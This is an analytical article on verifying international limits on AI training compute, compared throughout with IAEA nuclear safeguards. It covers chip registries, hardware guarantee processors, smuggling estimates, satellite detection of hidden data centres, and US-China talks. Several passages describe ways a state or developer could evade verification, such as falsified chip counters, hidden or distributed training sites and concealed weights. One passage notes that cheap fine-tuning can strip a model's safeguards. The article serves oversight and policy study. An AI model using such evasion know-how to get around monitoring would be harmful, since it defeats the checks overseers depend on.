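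The tests work poorly for some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model often produces its own training data as it goes, so nobody can put the data in random order beforehand. A dishonest developer might also hide finished weights in the data, with code that copies them out instead of calculating them. Even an honest repeat of the training can differ slightly from the original, because computers round their results and many chips do not always add numbers in the same order. The verifier has to decide how much difference to accept, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

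Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for hashing and time-stamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This commits the operator to a record before any check, as the electronic mailbox does at a nuclear fuel plant. The method provides evidence about known clusters but not undeclared ones.

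**Limiting the network.** Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between groups of chips is promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. They could still answer users' requests, because text requires little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires much more communication. In the example, this would give inspectors some assurance that the 20 million hours of inference and other work did not include a large training run, without access to the company's code. Developers may find ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly.

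An AI chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, or a second processor beside it could monitor it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" of this second kind, housed in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could produce verifiable records of what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Two rival countries might each supply one of two processors that have to agree, so that neither country would have to trust the other's processor.

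Inspectors would also have to check that the factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10%. These odds may be acceptable for catching a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but a single altered device could be enough to steal a model.

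Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on chips to report their own activity. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after the chips are sold. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors would be easier to add and replace, but less precise.

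Employees could tell inspectors in private whether the declaration matched the work they did. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, so many people would have to keep quiet about a false declaration for a project that size. A government might be able to keep the secret by using a small, loyal team, particularly if AI systems take over more of the work.

Koopmanschap and Barten add a last resort for chips that nobody can verify, which is to switch them off and check that they stay off. This is the closest equivalent to sealing a store of plutonium. It would be very expensive for the owner, so companies have a reason to support less drastic methods.

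### What was ready in late 2026

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years more research. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 suggest that the most powerful ones still did.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras, interviewing staff | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Cloud billing records | In commercial use |
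| Recognising AI training from power and network data | 95% accurate in tests with cooperative users, but no systematic tests against evasion |
| Confidential tests of a model on secured chips | Tried in a pilot by Britain's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenMined |
| Repeating samples of training | A few experiments |
| Hashing all of a data centre's traffic | Method published in 2026 |
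| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Proposed, probably with minor changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-resistant metering on or beside the chip | Proposed, with no working prototype in Ansari's April 2026 survey |

Some AI chips already count their own operations, but their makers designed the counters for finding faults. An owner who controls the chip's software could probably falsify the counts.

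Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a longer estimate for metering built into chips, with 18 months to four years of development and then four more years until enough chips have it. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, about the price of 140 chips at $30,000 each.

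Governments that signed an agreement at the end of 2026 could therefore check one another's declared chip inventories fairly well, provided they let inspectors in. But if one of them was determined to cheat, the others could not expect to account for its compute to within 1%.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Physical law helps nuclear inspectors because enrichment conserves uranium-235, which let the IAEA check South Africa's production years later. Missing material can also sometimes be found, as when workers at Tokai recovered plutonium from the gloveboxes. Chip-time can't be recovered later, whether or not it was used, and using it leaves no waste to measure. If the records for a period are poor, inspectors may never be able to account for all of its chip-time.

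*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a broader form of this objection, that AI is intangible software while nuclear material is physical. Counting chips answers this well for training, because the chips are physical and remain in place afterwards. Verifiers can also repeat parts of the training, whereas nuclear inspectors can't rerun a reactor's past year to see whether it produces the same plutonium.

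Neither answer covers the finished model. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves 8 kg less in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the accounts of chips and compute unchanged. A recipient can use or alter the copy with far less compute than the developer needed to train it. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, but a change this small would fall far below that limit.

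Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights of powerful models inside closely monitored data centres. This could work for new models if the security was good enough. It can't bring back models whose developers have already published the weights, and Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. An agreement based on compute can therefore provide some information about who trains the most demanding new models, but much less about who has existing models.

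The threshold is also less stable than a significant quantity. The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium year after year because the physics of a bomb does not change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in five years. The 1% measurement error at the data centre in the example could then hide the training of about 32 such models a quarter instead of one.

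Developers have meanwhile doubled the compute they use for their largest models about every six months, by the estimate Ansari cites. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many that are no longer exceptional, and one group of researchers has urged the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to stay focused on the largest models, but lower it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability.

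Koopmanschap and Barten reply that checks at declared data centres need not weaken as training requires less compute, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. This is convincing if inspectors can see everything a chip does or switch it off. It does not hold for a balance based on power meters and averages, because each year a 1% error is enough to hide the training of a more capable model than the year before. Baker and colleagues accept that separate sensors may be most useful in the early years of an agreement, when training a dangerous model still takes a large share of a data centre.

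They also set a more modest goal than the NPT's. They doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely by limiting compute. Verification would instead monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities became cheap to develop. A threshold that lost its value after some years could still have served this goal.

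It would need regular revision until then, and Aarne and Petrie expect governments to monitor and renegotiate the limits. The IAEA's board had still not updated the Additional Protocol's equipment lists by 2019, which gives reason to doubt that governments would do this in time.

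## Searching for AI training that nobody declared

Inspectors could account for every hour of chip-time at every declared data centre and still miss a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate task, which means making sure nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten split the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing each newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They conclude that the search for existing chips will fail first. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, a violator needs a smaller site, which is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

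### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to spot, several linked sites can work as one, and only a few companies make the chips. The closest nuclear practice is how the IAEA matches exporters' reports with importers' reports. The AI supply chain looks easier to follow than the nuclear one. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

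Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and that governments could halt production if they lost track of it. They list SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, a component these chips need. But a second supply chain is growing in China. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026. It also expects Chinese memory makers to increase their output through 2030. An inspectorate would need records from those factories too, and only China could provide access to them.

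*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide registry that records each chip's owners from the factory onwards. Chips are whole items with serial numbers, so a count of them should match the records exactly, as it should for fuel assemblies. Even a small discrepancy would matter because chips ship in such large numbers. Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of one family of chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. If 1% of them were missing from the registry, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for from one product in three months.

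A registry entry also does not show where a chip is now. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists three things that need to be checked after a sale: where the chip is, who has it and what they use it for.

### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the amount of smuggling gives some idea of how well such controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

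Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how much each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000.

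Both depend heavily on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about 25% of the smuggling (range 10–80%). It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on a measured success rate for chip tracking. Evidence about dealers is also thin. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

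Two of the clues resemble discrepancies that IAEA staff look for. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is like a difference between what a shipper sent and what a receiver has. Epoch AI says that possibly none of the missing processors went to China.

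The other clue comes from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, though customs offices can also classify the same goods differently or attribute them to different countries.

Detection can be slow. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI notes that US officials put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

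This record shows chip tracking under difficult conditions, because China does not enforce the American controls and selling the banned chips is legal there. Under an agreement that included China, its own authority would have to report each import, and inspectors could compare that report with the supplier's. That should make private smuggling much harder, but it would help less if the Chinese government, or any other, wanted to hide the chips.

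### Heat, cooling and electricity

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, roughly 170 times as much as a centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year. A site with 25,000 would give off as much heat as the reactor Syria was building at Dair Alzour. Large data centres are therefore closer to reactors than to enrichment plants in how easily analysts can find them.

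The best clue is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or very large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out. In a test they cite, Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Nobody was trying to hide those data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis.

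Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible construction with the dates that companies announce, and recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification. Baker and colleagues also class them as a supplement to stronger methods. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace, and the pictures would still show only the outside of a building.

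Electricity records could reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, which is a possible sign of a data centre. The IAEA used such records in South Africa to check how much uranium an enrichment plant could have produced. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power around the clock. An outside inspectorate would also need the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding a data centre could tell the utility to withhold or falsify its records.

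### How soon inspectors would have to find a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be for searchers to find it, but not how likely they are to find it or how long the search would take. They judge that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents could be detected if nobody conceals them. If someone does, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

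The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a State would need to turn material into bomb parts. A similar goal for AI could be based on how long a hidden site would need to finish a banned training run. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table is based on the assumptions that each H100-equivalent can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training runs at 40% of that speed.

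| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a larger scale | 7 hours | 10 months |

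If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need a site so large that satellite analysts would have a good chance of seeing it during the months of training. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could finish training in a month at a site that analysts would probably overlook. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is an intermediate case, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about 29 days.

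Inspectors would often be too late if they waited for a large site to start operating, so they would have to notice it during construction. This would give them more time, but they may still not have enough evidence to tell what the site is for. Syria, for example, worked at Dair Alzour for six years before other governments told the IAEA what they thought the building was.

### Suppliers, staff and spies

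A hidden data centre needs transformers, chillers and network equipment as well as chips. Suppliers' records of these sales could point to a building with no declared purpose, much as purchases of barite helped the IAEA test Syria's account of Dair Alzour. This evidence would be weaker than chip records because many other customers buy the same equipment. Large cloud companies could also report suspicious customers. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief whose recommendations do not represent the UN's own position, compares these companies with banks that check for money laundering and airlines that check passenger lists.

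Employees may know things that satellite images can't show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest methods to introduce, since neither needs new technology, but they can't say how well these would work. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people, so employee reports, like satellite images, are less useful for finding them.

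National intelligence agencies could look for undeclared training by intercepting communications or recruiting informants. Outsiders exposed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but governments have also given the IAEA false tips and late ones. An AI inspectorate would have to expect both kinds.

It would also be less likely to confirm a tip afterwards, because chips leave no traces like the uranium particles found in Iran. If an owner had removed the chips, inspectors might find only a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, which would be suspicious but would not show what the chips had done.

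### Training spread over many sites

A violator might divide the work among many places, each too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart expect that an agreement against large training runs would push violators to do this, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Visiting every candidate site would take years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate that made 3,000 visits a year, about as many as the IAEA, could visit each site above 10 megawatts at least twice a year, but would need three to ten years to visit every site above 0.1 megawatts once. The list of candidates would also omit any building that nobody knew was a data centre.

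Spreading training across many sites also creates problems for the violator. The sites have to exchange data, usually over slower connections than those inside a data centre, and more people could reveal what they are doing. If each of 50 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, there would be a 64% chance that inspectors found at least one. But finding one small site would prove little, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* warns that its owner could deny having done anything forbidden. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, therefore proposes restricting the speed of connections between unmonitored groups of chips.

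Besides searching for buildings, MIRI would guard against secret projects by monitoring chip supplies and data centres, checking how owners use their chips, and banning risky research. The research ban might slow the fall in the compute that a secret project needs. But it would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a researcher can do much of the work with only a few chips.

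### Reconstructing the first inventory

If every new chip were registered, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. The first inventory would therefore be critical. The IAEA faced the same problem in South Africa, where it had to reconstruct years of enrichment from old records.

Suppose that chip makers' records show deliveries of 1 million chips to a country. Inspectors count the 920,000 chips that owners there declare, and the owners document another 30,000 as scrapped. The remaining 50,000 could be in a secret data centre, in another country or in a warehouse whose owner forgot to report them. Inspectors would have to check the scrapped chips too, since an owner could report a working chip as scrapped.

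The worldwide figures are not yet good enough for such a balance. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million advanced chips it counts, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. It has linked many more chips to a company but not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the rest and leave on the order of a million chips unexplained. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

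Even that limit depends on accurate bookkeeping. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimate of the world's stock after finding that it had counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice. The error had inflated the estimate by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, which is more than the central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China. Governments with access to sales ledgers should do better than outsiders, but they would have to reconcile the records of many companies, resellers and countries.

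Delay makes the task bigger. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would rise from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, and a 5% error in measuring it would rise from 1 million to 2.5 million.

An early mistake in counting chips may matter less over time than one in counting plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, because chips fail and fall behind newer models. If production continued to grow at that rate, 1 million missing H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the world's stock to less than 1% in two years. However, an agreement that stopped production would also stop this share from shrinking, and the missing chips would become more useful as training methods improved.

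Holders of undeclared chips also need a reason to report them. A company with smuggled chips might fear that its suppliers would cut it off if it declared them. An amnesty for chips reported by a fixed date could make the first inventory more complete, but it would mean forgiving past smuggling. The terms would have to be clear beforehand, which they were not when South Korea and Romania disclosed violations to the IAEA.

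### Access to a suspect building

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wide access to declared nuclear sites and narrower access elsewhere. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors enter any building at a declared data centre or chip factory on short notice, and let them ask to see buildings elsewhere if they can point to something unexplained, such as a 10-megawatt power connection or a missing shipment of chips.

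At a suspect building, inspectors would mainly need to find out whether it contained AI chips and how many. They could count racks, compare serial numbers with the registry and measure the power supply without reading any code. The owner could ask for a version of managed access to protect everything else. If inspectors found undeclared chips, they would need records containing trade secrets to learn what the owner had done with them. They could examine these records on the jointly secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose for declared training runs.

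The protocol's alternatives to entering a site, such as taking samples nearby, would be less useful for AI because there is nothing to sample outside a data centre. Inspectors might instead accept a temporary power cut to the building, or meters on its power lines, while they negotiated access.

Military sites are the hardest case. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and their governments would not want rivals to learn what it does or where it runs. Yet an exemption for military data centres would give every government a legal place to hide a training run. Governments could agree to count the chips at military sites without asking about their use, which would at least limit how much computing power the exemption covered.

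Rival states have accepted inspection of this kind before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University describes Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Utah. They watched a known gate for one product, so their work was more like monitoring a declared chip factory than searching for a secret data centre.

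### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for an international AI agency that would begin by helping national AI safety institutes test models. It would then develop common standards, monitor whether countries followed them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulations import the most advanced chips. According to the paper, this could take decades, as it did for nuclear energy, but each step would build support for the next.

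Access to chips is an incentive for countries that cannot make their own, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of them. China still needs foreign chips, but needs them less as its own production grows. The agency would therefore find it hardest to reward or punish the two countries whose training matters most.

They are also nuclear-weapon States, which open only selected civilian plants to the IAEA. To check them fully, an AI agency would need powers over them that the IAEA has never had. It would also lack a credible final sanction, since each can veto Security Council action. The INF Treaty suggests that great powers will accept inspection if their rival accepts the same, so a bilateral system may be a better model for the core of an agreement. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which compares INF inspections with those of the IAEA and the chemical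 weapons inspectorate, expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid.

Private companies run many nuclear plants and report through national authorities, so the fact that companies develop AI while States sign treaties is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Companies might even extend a government's reach abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% by investment value. American law could require those operators to report what their customers do. Other governments might regard this as American surveillance and prefer local companies, which would reduce the American share.

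People also disagree about whether the nuclear record shows that verification works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest widely adopted systems, which include IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. It also reports that weaker, earlier systems missed some serious violations. These findings support giving an AI agency wide powers from the start, though they leave out any violation that nobody detected.

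Inspectors may also be refused entry to a site they have detected, as when North Korea kept them out of its two waste sites. Almost 15 months passed between the finding that Iran was non-compliant and its referral to the Security Council. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP one after another. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance what happens after a refusal, for example an automatic stop to chip deliveries. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the site contained.

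The IAEA took forty years from its foundation to adopt the model Additional Protocol. Sales of AI computing power currently double every nine months, so an AI agency that learned at the same pace would be decades behind the technology. But governments would not have to relearn everything, because they already know from Iraq that inspectors confined to declared sites can miss a whole programme.

### Where the talks stand

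The United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about inspection. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this agreement with talks about military AI, but warned that the two governments disagreed about the role of the United Nations and other multilateral bodies.

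In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the talks as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

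Like the special report that a State sends to the IAEA after a loss of nuclear material, the incident channel relies on the State to admit that something has gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first need rules that make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

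On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were setting up the incident channel.

Proposals from researchers go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and track the chips. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the current talks to cover comprehensive AI governance, let alone an exchange of chip inventories.

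Governments can start looking for undeclared training without an agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even with a good count of China's chips, the US government would not know how China uses them, and calls for identity checks on the customers who buy or rent them. Such monitoring could give the US government an early estimate of China's inventory, but other countries could not check it.
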